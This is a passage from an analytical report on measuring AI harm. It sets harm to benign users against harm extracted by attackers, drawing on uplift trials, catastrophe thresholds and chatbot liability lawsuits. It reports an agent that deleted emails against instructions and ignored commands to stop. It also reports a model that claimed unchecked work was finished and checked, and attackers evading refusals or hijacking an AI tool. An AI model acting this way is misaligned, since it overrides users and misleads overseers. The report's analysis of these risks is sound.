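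The researchers tested for excessively long and repetitive answers rather than harmful content. They recorded the share of prompts kept in each round so they could multiply the shares to calculate the failure's probability under random prompts. An attacker who can tell which attempts came closest can search in a similar way without calculating the probability. The one-in-a-million figure would still be correct for random prompts, but it would greatly understate that attacker's chance of success.

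Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much a forecast worsens when a test contains only weaker attacks than those that follow. They told a small model to keep a password secret, then forecast how likely the most effective prompt was to extract it. When they drew the test prompts only from their mildest family of attacks, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

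They also propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. It also worked when the test contained only the mildest attacks, but that required examples of the stronger attacks during training. A company would not have examples of an attack that nobody had invented yet.

Forecasts should work better for attackers who ask directly and give up after a refusal because, like ordinary users, they don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would include new attacks, but only after someone has tried them. When a company publishes a forecast for attackers, it should therefore state that the forecast covers only the kinds of attack it tested, and include an estimate of how much it would cost to find a new attack.

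## How severe each kind of harm is

Harm to benign users and harm extracted by attackers both range from trivial to fatal. Many people think benign-user harm is frequent and mild, while extracted harm is rare and severe. This is partly right about typical cases, but much of the evidence for it comes from rating the content of responses instead of measuring what happened to anyone.

### Microsoft's comparison of prompts and responses

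Hu and colleagues at Microsoft made the most direct comparison by rating prompts and responses on the same scale. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, which the researchers sent to GPT-5.1 or GPT-4. Annotators then rated each prompt and each response separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high).

Most responses (763) were less severe than their prompts, and 447 were equally severe. The other 40 were more severe, and 32 of those followed safe prompts. In one case, the prompt only stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture, and GPT-4 added a description of how it crushes fingers. The table, calculated from the published counts, compares harmful responses to safe prompts with harmful responses to harmful prompts.

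| Severity of response | After 396 safe prompts | After 854 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 (7.3%) | 66 (7.7%) |
| Medium | 3 (0.8%) | 36 (4.2%) |
| High | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |

Low-severity responses were about as common after safe prompts as after harmful ones, but medium-severity responses were over five times as common after harmful prompts. All seven high-severity responses followed harmful prompts, which fits the common view, but seven cases are weak evidence for it. Harmful prompts made up 68% of the set, so if every prompt had been equally likely to produce a high-severity response, all seven would still have followed harmful prompts about 7% of the time.

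A content severity rating can also differ greatly from the severity of any harm. In one of the seven cases, the prompt mentioned an interest in bondage equipment, and GPT-5.1 replied with detailed safety advice. The reply got the highest rating for sexual content because it was so detailed, although it would probably have made a real user safer. The prompt also doesn't read like an attack, so the study's "harmful prompts" are not the same as prompts from attackers.

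The annotators wrote the prompts themselves, so the percentages are not rates for real traffic. The researchers also turned off the content filters and tested only single exchanges in English. The four categories leave out bad medical advice, fraud, cyberattacks, weapons and everything an agent might do, so the study could not have found many of the most serious harms of either kind.

Hu and colleagues also sent 600 public prompts to six models, again without filters. A GPT-5 grader rated between 6.3% and 14.0% of responses to safe prompts as harmful. Some of these were accurate historical or educational answers that the grader rated as violent.

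### Severe harm to benign users

Deaths are the strongest challenge to the common view. The families of two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that the companies' chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but not whether the teenager would otherwise have lived. Such a death counts as benign-user harm if the user had not sought the harmful replies, and goes on the separate line for distressed people if the user had worked around a safeguard to get them.

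Psychiatrists have also described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. The chatbots may have made the illness worse, but people who are becoming ill may also spend more time talking to chatbots. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, about one in 2,100 conversations showed signs that the user's beliefs had actually become distorted. This is some evidence that such harm occurs, but it doesn't show how many users became ill or whether they would have become ill anyway.

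Researchers would find it very hard to show that a chatbot changes the number of deaths across a whole population. Suppose one person in 10,000 would die by suicide during a study, and a chatbot raised that risk by a tenth. Researchers would need about 16 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet among 100 million users, the same increase would mean 1,000 more deaths. The lack of an established causal effect is therefore weak evidence that the harm is mild. For the same reason, a chatbot could prevent many deaths without anyone being able to show it.

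When an agent destroys data, the cause is usually easier to establish because a log can record the agent's commands. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recounts a February 2026 incident in which a user asked an agent called OpenClaw to review an inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action itself. The agent lost this restriction when it compressed its record of the conversation, and began deleting emails. It kept going despite repeated commands to stop, until the user shut down the process.

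Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing goals users have set. The company also checked 886 everyday uses by its own staff for mistakes. In 41 cases the model presented an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not. In one case, an employee asked the model to monitor a software release. The model reported that everything was healthy because it was searching for one type of error while tens of thousands of another type accumulated. It later underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20.

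The damage from such a mistake depends heavily on the agent's access. An agent that can only read an inbox cannot delete it, but one that controls a hospital's records could endanger patients through a similar misunderstanding. As people give agents more access, harm to benign users can become more severe even if the agents make fewer mistakes.

Small harms can also add up to a large one. If bad advice costs each of two million people $50, the total loss is $100 million, but few of them would report it and no single case would justify an investigation. An attacker who stole $100 million from one bank would cause the same financial loss but attract far more attention.

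Harm extracted by attackers is not always severe. Someone who asks a chatbot for a more convincing scam letter may take $50 from each of many victims, and such scams can be both frequent and mild. Severity varies within both kinds of harm, but people commonly compare a typical mistake with the worst attack.

### How researchers measure uplift

A severe attack adds little to extracted harm if the attacker would have done just as well without the AI, so a test of uplift needs to compare how attackers do with and without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers usually use "uplift" for gains in capability that may create risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable improvement.

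Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Testing the AI alone helps reveal whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on its answer. Their main measure is the ratio

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If performance means the chance of success, the share of successes due to the AI is 1 − 1/U. The ratio U does not measure how much harm the AI adds, because it is 5 whether the chance of success rises from one in a million to five in a million or from 10% to 50%.

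If nobody succeeds without the AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the AI has given people a new capability, but it can easily occur by chance in a small trial. If each of ten people had a 5% chance of success without the AI, all ten would fail about 60% of the time.

Expert ratings are a cheaper substitute for a trial, but experts can disagree widely. Anthropic asks experts to rate uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

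### Trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

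The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. After the trial, the researchers combined the results and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI could have lowered success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. A fivefold increase is unlikely for the models in this trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an increase of that size as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect.

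The result may not apply to newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one task in which participants had to choose materials before working with them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a correct combination of materials and method, so the success rate for the hands-on step could have been 41% instead of 21%. Bad advice from the models explained part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

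AI helped much more with biology problems done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. With AI, they also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information.

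The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The two trials differed in their models and participants as well as their tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Someone who becomes much better at planning an attack may still fail to carry it out, though the plan could be useful to someone with more laboratory experience.

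Developers' own trials use newer models but are usually small. Anthropic gave seven PhD chemists Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and compared them with three who had only the internet. The company reported significant uplift, but one unusually good or bad chemist in the group of three could change the result considerably. In a biological exercise, five teams with the model reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, although none produced a plan without critical gaps.

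The baseline can matter as much as the number of participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used a new model, Beam, with novices who used another model, Kimi K3. Each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The results were not statistically significant. Comparing a model with another model is a good way to estimate how much one more release adds to the risk, but it can hide a gradual increase. If each of ten successive models raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.2, none would seem much more dangerous than the last, but together they would raise it about sixfold.

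### Trials in cyberattacks

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Most differences in attack completion were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for people with technical backgrounds.

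That picture was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour from simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, at a total cost of less than $20. A person had to intervene only occasionally, when a process stopped responding.

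The challenges involved vulnerable systems that nobody was defending, so the agent's success does not directly show how much harm it could cause. Sperisen and colleagues point out that defenders can use AI too. But the result shows how quickly an uplift estimate can become outdated. A risk estimate based on the 2025 trial would have treated the harder attacks as beyond novices even after an agent could carry them out.

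It is also unclear which attackers gain the most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. AI was associated with large gains for experienced teams and worse results for less skilled ones, the reverse of RAND's tentative pattern. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. If skilled attackers do gain more, extracted harm could become more severe even without many new attackers.

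### Why refusal tests can mislead

A refusal test checks whether a model answers requests that it should refuse. If every answer counts as extracted harm, the test will overstate the harm from information that attackers could easily find elsewhere. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measured both the quality of a model's instructions and its uplift. In their trial for Amazon, 527 people with limited technical knowledge planned attacks using either an unreleased model or the internet. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

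| Type of weapon | Instructions rated expert level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model often gave expert-level instructions for all four types of weapon, but it provided material uplift for only one. Amazon then added safeguards for the radiological risks, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The trial measured only the quality of plans, since nobody could ethically carry them out.

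A study can also report "no material uplift" when there was some uplift. To count uplift as material, Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of a rating scale's range, both when the model helped write a new plan and when it helped revise an old one. They also corrected strictly for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and prefer to report results with and without them. For estimating expected harm, the size of each effect and its uncertainty are more useful than a yes-or-no result.

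A refusal test can partly avoid overstating harm by separating common knowledge from information that few people have. Of the 542 prompts in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 249 cover the most dangerous biological topics and 149 cover research that could be useful or harmful. The other 144 cover ordinary biology, including commonly known facts about risky subjects, and a model should never refuse them. Marshall and colleagues say the test measures whether a model answers, not what it can do. They see it as a complement to uplift trials, which cost more and take longer.

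Refusal tests can also understate extracted harm, because an attacker may get useful help without any single answer being dangerous. Even if every fact in a plan is public, finding and ordering the right ones can take skill that the attacker lacks. In RAND's trial, novices gained most at the beginning of an attack, when AI may have taught them the basics or motivated them to continue. A model that refuses every request for a finished attack could still provide that kind of help.

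An attacker can also split a project between several models, giving each only a harmless part or exploiting differences in what they refuse. Refusals may only slow the attacker down. Half of the AI users in RAND's trial met refusals, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-up messages.

### Catastrophe thresholds

Companies' safety frameworks and some laws set thresholds for the most severe harms. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, but it has concluded that the model does not meet the CB-2 threshold.

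These thresholds concern what a model could enable, so a model can cross one without harming anyone. They also leave out harms that are large only in total. Gupta and colleagues' framework, for example, covers attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, likewise defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 1,000 people in 1,000 separate incidents, no incident would reach Amazon's threshold of 100, though a single attack that killed 100 people would.

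A single large event deserves different treatment because it can overwhelm hospitals and gives nobody a chance to learn from the first few cases and prevent the rest. By contrast, a company can correct bad medical advice after early reports if it recognises the pattern. This difference justifies a special safeguard against catastrophes, but an estimate should still include smaller harms. A company that reports only whether its models cross catastrophe thresholds tells readers almost nothing about harm to benign users.

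A benign user's agent could hardly cross the CB thresholds, because they concern help for people trying to produce weapons. But Anthropic has another category for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals autonomously and hide what they are doing. The concern is that such a system could greatly and irreversibly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe if somebody directed it towards that goal, "either deliberately or inadvertently".

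This category does not require an attacker, so in principle it could include an agent working for a benign user. Anthropic considers the category applicable to Mythos 5.1 but does not believe the model raises the risk above its previous assessment. In the OpenClaw incident, the agent showed two of the warning signs by acting without permission and ignoring commands to stop. But it had access only to one person's emails, far less access than an agent would need to cause a catastrophe, and its actions were visible.

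An honest mistake could also be catastrophic without meeting Anthropic's definition. If an agent controlling a power grid misunderstood an instruction and shut the grid down, people could die even though the agent had hidden nothing. A framework that covers only weapons and concealed misbehaviour would leave out that risk.

Many agents could also fail at once because they use the same model. Suppose a faulty update caused one in every 1,000 of ten million agents to destroy files worth $5,000. The losses would total $50 million across 10,000 benign users. Under a threshold based on a single incident, this could count as one large event or 10,000 small ones, so the threshold should specify how to count failures with a common cause.

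## Who bears the cost and who is held responsible

Equally severe harms can fall on different people. Harm to benign users usually falls first on the users and their families, while harm extracted by attackers falls mostly on people who never used the product. This difference affects how much a company gains by preventing the harm and what it can argue when somebody sues.

### Where the loss falls first

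Two lawsuits from 2026 are fairly typical of serious benign-user harm. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. If the allegations are true, the patients and their families have already suffered most of the harm. The company loses money only if they sue successfully or if customers leave. Smaller losses rarely lead to lawsuits, since a lawyer would cost more than the user lost.

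An attacker's victims also may not know that an AI system was involved. Someone who loses money to a scam letter can't tell which chatbot wrote it, if any did.

When an outsider attacks through an AI tool, the first loss usually falls on the person or organisation that uses the tool. In October 2026 hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group and that North Korea denies it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes an intrusion that took five months. In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool, which let the attackers learn about his colleagues. In September they put another engineer through fake job interviews that ended with a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they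 used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to drain the wallets.

Constantin's account doesn't mention hidden instructions, so this may not strictly have been prompt injection, but the cost fell the same way. Binance pledged to cover all customer losses, and by 31 October it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Even if Binance recovers all of that, it will have lost about $3.5 billion.

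Counting the whole sum as harm from AI would be a mistake, because the hijacked tool was one of several steps and the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer. If they could have reached the two developers' systems without the tool, the AI's share of the harm is close to zero.

### Why harm to outsiders costs a company less

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A user who gets dangerous advice can cancel their subscription and warn friends, but an outsider hurt by an attacker has no subscription to cancel, and the attacker may be a customer who is satisfied with the service.

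A company that looked only at its own accounts would value a safeguard at

Saving = user harm prevented × share that returns to the company + outsider harm prevented × share that returns to the company

A company can bear a much larger share of the harm to its users than of the harm to outsiders. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of harm. If all the harm would fall on users, and the company would bear 40% of it through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguard saves the company $1.6 million, which is more than it costs. If the harm would fall on outsiders and the company would bear only 10% of it, the saving is $400,000. The company would then leave the safeguard out, although it would prevent just as much harm.

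The market doesn't protect users perfectly either. Users may like conversations that could harm them, as the feedback in the Claude study suggested, and a company loses few customers over such harm until something goes badly wrong.

Protecting outsiders can also harm a company's reputation, in addition to the money it spends on the safeguard. Families of people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's leaders did not warn the police about the attacker partly because a warning would have revealed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT (Insurance Journal, 2026). In later complaints, plaintiffs allege that the company's global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

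Several things partly offset the weaker incentive, including lawsuits by outsiders. Outsiders never accepted the terms of use, so the company can't accuse them of breaking those terms. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced more than 50 such suits by September 2026. *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (Global News) reports 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If the two outlets counted in the same way, most of the suits came from a single attack. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how often either kind of harm occurs.

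Governments can also act, even if they aren't customers. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and sued the company in June 2026. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, those eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with violence, so one claim about misleading customers covers harm to both users and outsiders.

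These offsets work best for conspicuous harm. A mass shooting leads to an investigation that may uncover the chat logs, but ten thousand small frauds probably won't lead to one.

### Defects, misuse and other people's crimes

Most of the American suits rely on product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. California courts treat a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. A missing warning can also be a defect. Plaintiffs usually add a negligence claim, which does require proof of carelessness.

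Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go forward in the case of a teenager who had died by suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims.

A manufacturer has to allow for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under someone's feet may be defective even though it was made for sitting. In California, misuse defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages according to the user's share of the fault.

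A crime by somebody else can relieve a company of responsibility for harm, even if the company made a mistake first. Lawyers call such a crime an intervening cause. But it usually doesn't relieve the company if the risk of that crime is what made the mistake careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its rooms without locks can still be held partly responsible for a burglary.

### Raine v. OpenAI

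Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that he first used ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. By January 2025 the chatbot was discussing methods of suicide with him, and by April it was helping him plan. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The family calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", which asserts both that the design was defective and that the harm was foreseeable.

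OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that, if anything about ChatGPT had contributed, the harm came from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to the filing quoted by Futurism.

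OpenAI's misuse argument relies partly on its own rules. Its terms of use forbid users to bypass protective measures, and the company says Adam did so. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI also cites its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the reply of the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

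The terms of use are weak evidence that the misuse was unforeseeable. A company usually forbids something because it expects some people to do it, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refer people in distress to help. The terms may help OpenAI more in persuading a jury that Adam shared the fault. The 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation.

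If OpenAI's account is right, Adam's death should be counted separately, with other cases of distressed people who get round a safeguard. But OpenAI both sorts the conversations and is the defendant, so it has a financial reason to record such cases as misuse, which could reduce what it owes in court. Outside reviewers should therefore check a sample of these cases before anyone relies on the company's count.

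On 3 February 2026 a judge joined Raine to eleven other cases, over the objection of Adam's father. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took charge. In the petition that led to the order, other plaintiffs challenge features that any user would encounter, such as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and flattery that mirrors the user's emotions. The misuse defence is harder to make against these claims because users don't have to bypass anything to reach those features.

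MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. In October another group of plaintiffs expected its cases to be added. So Raine is still some way from trial, and the misuse defence appears to be untested.

### The Tumbler Ridge cases

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and injured dozens more before taking her own life. One of the complaints concerns Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe injuries. According to Michigan Public's (2026) summary of the complaint, an automated system at OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The complaint alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, but the managers only deactivated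 the account, and the attacker opened another.

The plaintiffs argue on two grounds that OpenAI could have foreseen the shooting: it knew some users would plan violence, and it knew about the shooter in particular. The Gebala suit lists earlier attacks and claims that OpenAI had "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence", according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). The first legal claim over the shooting, which Fortune (2026) reported in March, alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event.

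Every large chatbot company has general knowledge, so a court that treated it as sufficient would expose all of them to suits over their users' crimes. Specific knowledge exists in far fewer cases, but requiring it may make a company that monitors conversations carefully easier to sue than one that never looks, because the company that monitors will know more about its dangerous users.

OpenAI's defence depends on what it is accused of having known. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, the company argued it could not have known what the attacker planned. That argument is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, which involve an account OpenAI had flagged and closed. In September 2026 it argued instead that those cases should be heard in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California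 court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province sued OpenAI in California that same month.

On 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it lacks the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from Tarasoff, a 1976 California case about a patient who told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman and later did. A therapist sees one patient at a time and is trained to judge the threat, while OpenAI has more than a billion users. But the plaintiffs say that trained staff had already judged this threat to be serious.

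OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The number of refusals suggests that she kept trying, but it doesn't show how many answers she got. Shortly before the motion, a judge refused to keep the logs entirely sealed, so they could settle some of this.

A court can also protect an outsider without a duty to warn, by ordering a company to block a user's account. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge ordered that his account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such an order places little burden on the company, but it works only if the victim learns of the danger in time.

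### How the word "misuse" moves the cost

In both cases the company's argument shifts responsibility to the person who typed the prompts. If that argument succeeded in Raine, the loss would stay with that person's own family. The loss in the Tumbler Ridge cases would stay with people who had typed nothing, because the attacker is dead and her estate is unlikely to be able to pay.

The amounts can differ even when a jury divides the fault the same way. Suppose a California jury finds $10 million in losses: $4 million in medical costs and lost earnings, and $6 million for suffering. It puts 10% of the fault on the company and 90% on the user.

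| Who is suing | Company pays | Loss left with the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's family | $1 million | $9 million |
| An outsider whom the user hurt | $4.6 million | $5.4 million |

A user's own fault reduces the whole award, so the family recovers 10% of it. An outsider with no fault can collect all the financial losses from either wrongdoer, but the company owes only 10% of the award for suffering. The second row assumes that the violent user can't pay. It also assumes that California law applies, which is uncertain for victims in Canada.

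Outsiders do better in this example only if the court holds the company liable. If the judge accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn, or that the shooting broke the chain of responsibility, the victims may recover nothing. Misuse by the user, by contrast, often reduces an award without eliminating it.

### When ordinary use hurts an outsider

The counts of harm to benign users and harm extracted by attackers don't always match the two groups of victims. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

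Soelberg's conversations led to two lawsuits. First County Bank, the executor of his mother's estate, sued in state court, and that case is now in the same proceeding as Raine. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge to wait for the state cases, but he refused in April 2026. The legal claims are largely the same in both suits (Daily Journal, 2026), although one plaintiff represents the user and the other his victim.

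If ChatGPT introduced the violent purpose, both deaths count as benign-user harm, even though Adams was an outsider. The allegation that it "validated" an existing belief leaves unclear whether it did. An estimate should record who was harmed separately from what the user intended. Otherwise, readers will assume that all harm to outsiders comes from attackers.

Agents make this more common, because an agent with a harmless instruction can damage somebody else's property. In a ruling that Techdirt discussed in August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. It is hard to decide which person. If an agent breaks into another company's server because that was the quickest way to finish a task, the user may not have wanted it to.

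### How legislation divides the two

The European Union's AI Act doesn't divide harm by the user's intent. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. The definition covers honest users who misunderstand the product and can cover malicious users whose behaviour is predictable. A separate article requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, a threat closer to prompt injection.

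The Act's reporting duties also combine the two counts. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report an incident, or ten if someone died. The definition applies regardless of who wanted the harm, so regulators who need separate counts will have to ask for reports to include the user's apparent intent.

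A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. Its developer instead has duties under the rules for general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to establishing who pays. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not merely because a third party's act contributed to the damage. An outsider hurt by a violent user could therefore recover full compensation from the maker, but would first have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury.

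American states have mostly legislated to protect users. New York requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 has similar rules, adds protections for minors, and lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It will also require operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but those reports will not count people at risk whom the chatbot missed.

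| Law | Whom its duties mainly protect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Users and outsiders | Originally due on 2 August 2026; in May 2026 negotiators agreed to delay it to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Users and outsiders | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
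| EU Product Liability Directive | Users and outsiders | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | Users | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Users, especially minors | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports start on 1 July 2027 |

If a violent user kills a stranger with a chatbot's help, neither of California's statutes, SB 243 and SB 53, covers the victim. SB 243 sets duties towards users, and SB 53 covers the public only above its catastrophe threshold. The victim's family would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are asking the courts to apply.

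## Which safeguards and threat models each count calls for

A fix for harm extracted by attackers may do nothing for harm to benign users, and vice versa. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its tests suggested that their cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult to break. But Anthropic also reported that the models had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions for its own chat service, which would not help people who use the models through another company's app.

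### Two threat models

An attacker's threat model describes someone who is trying to obtain something, so it lists a goal, skill, access, budget and target. A benign user's threat model, in which nobody intends harm, lists the conditions under which an ordinary mistake would hurt someone: the population, their vulnerability, the setting, the length of use and their trust in the answer. The table shows both threat models for two invented cases.

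| Attacker | Example | Benign user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
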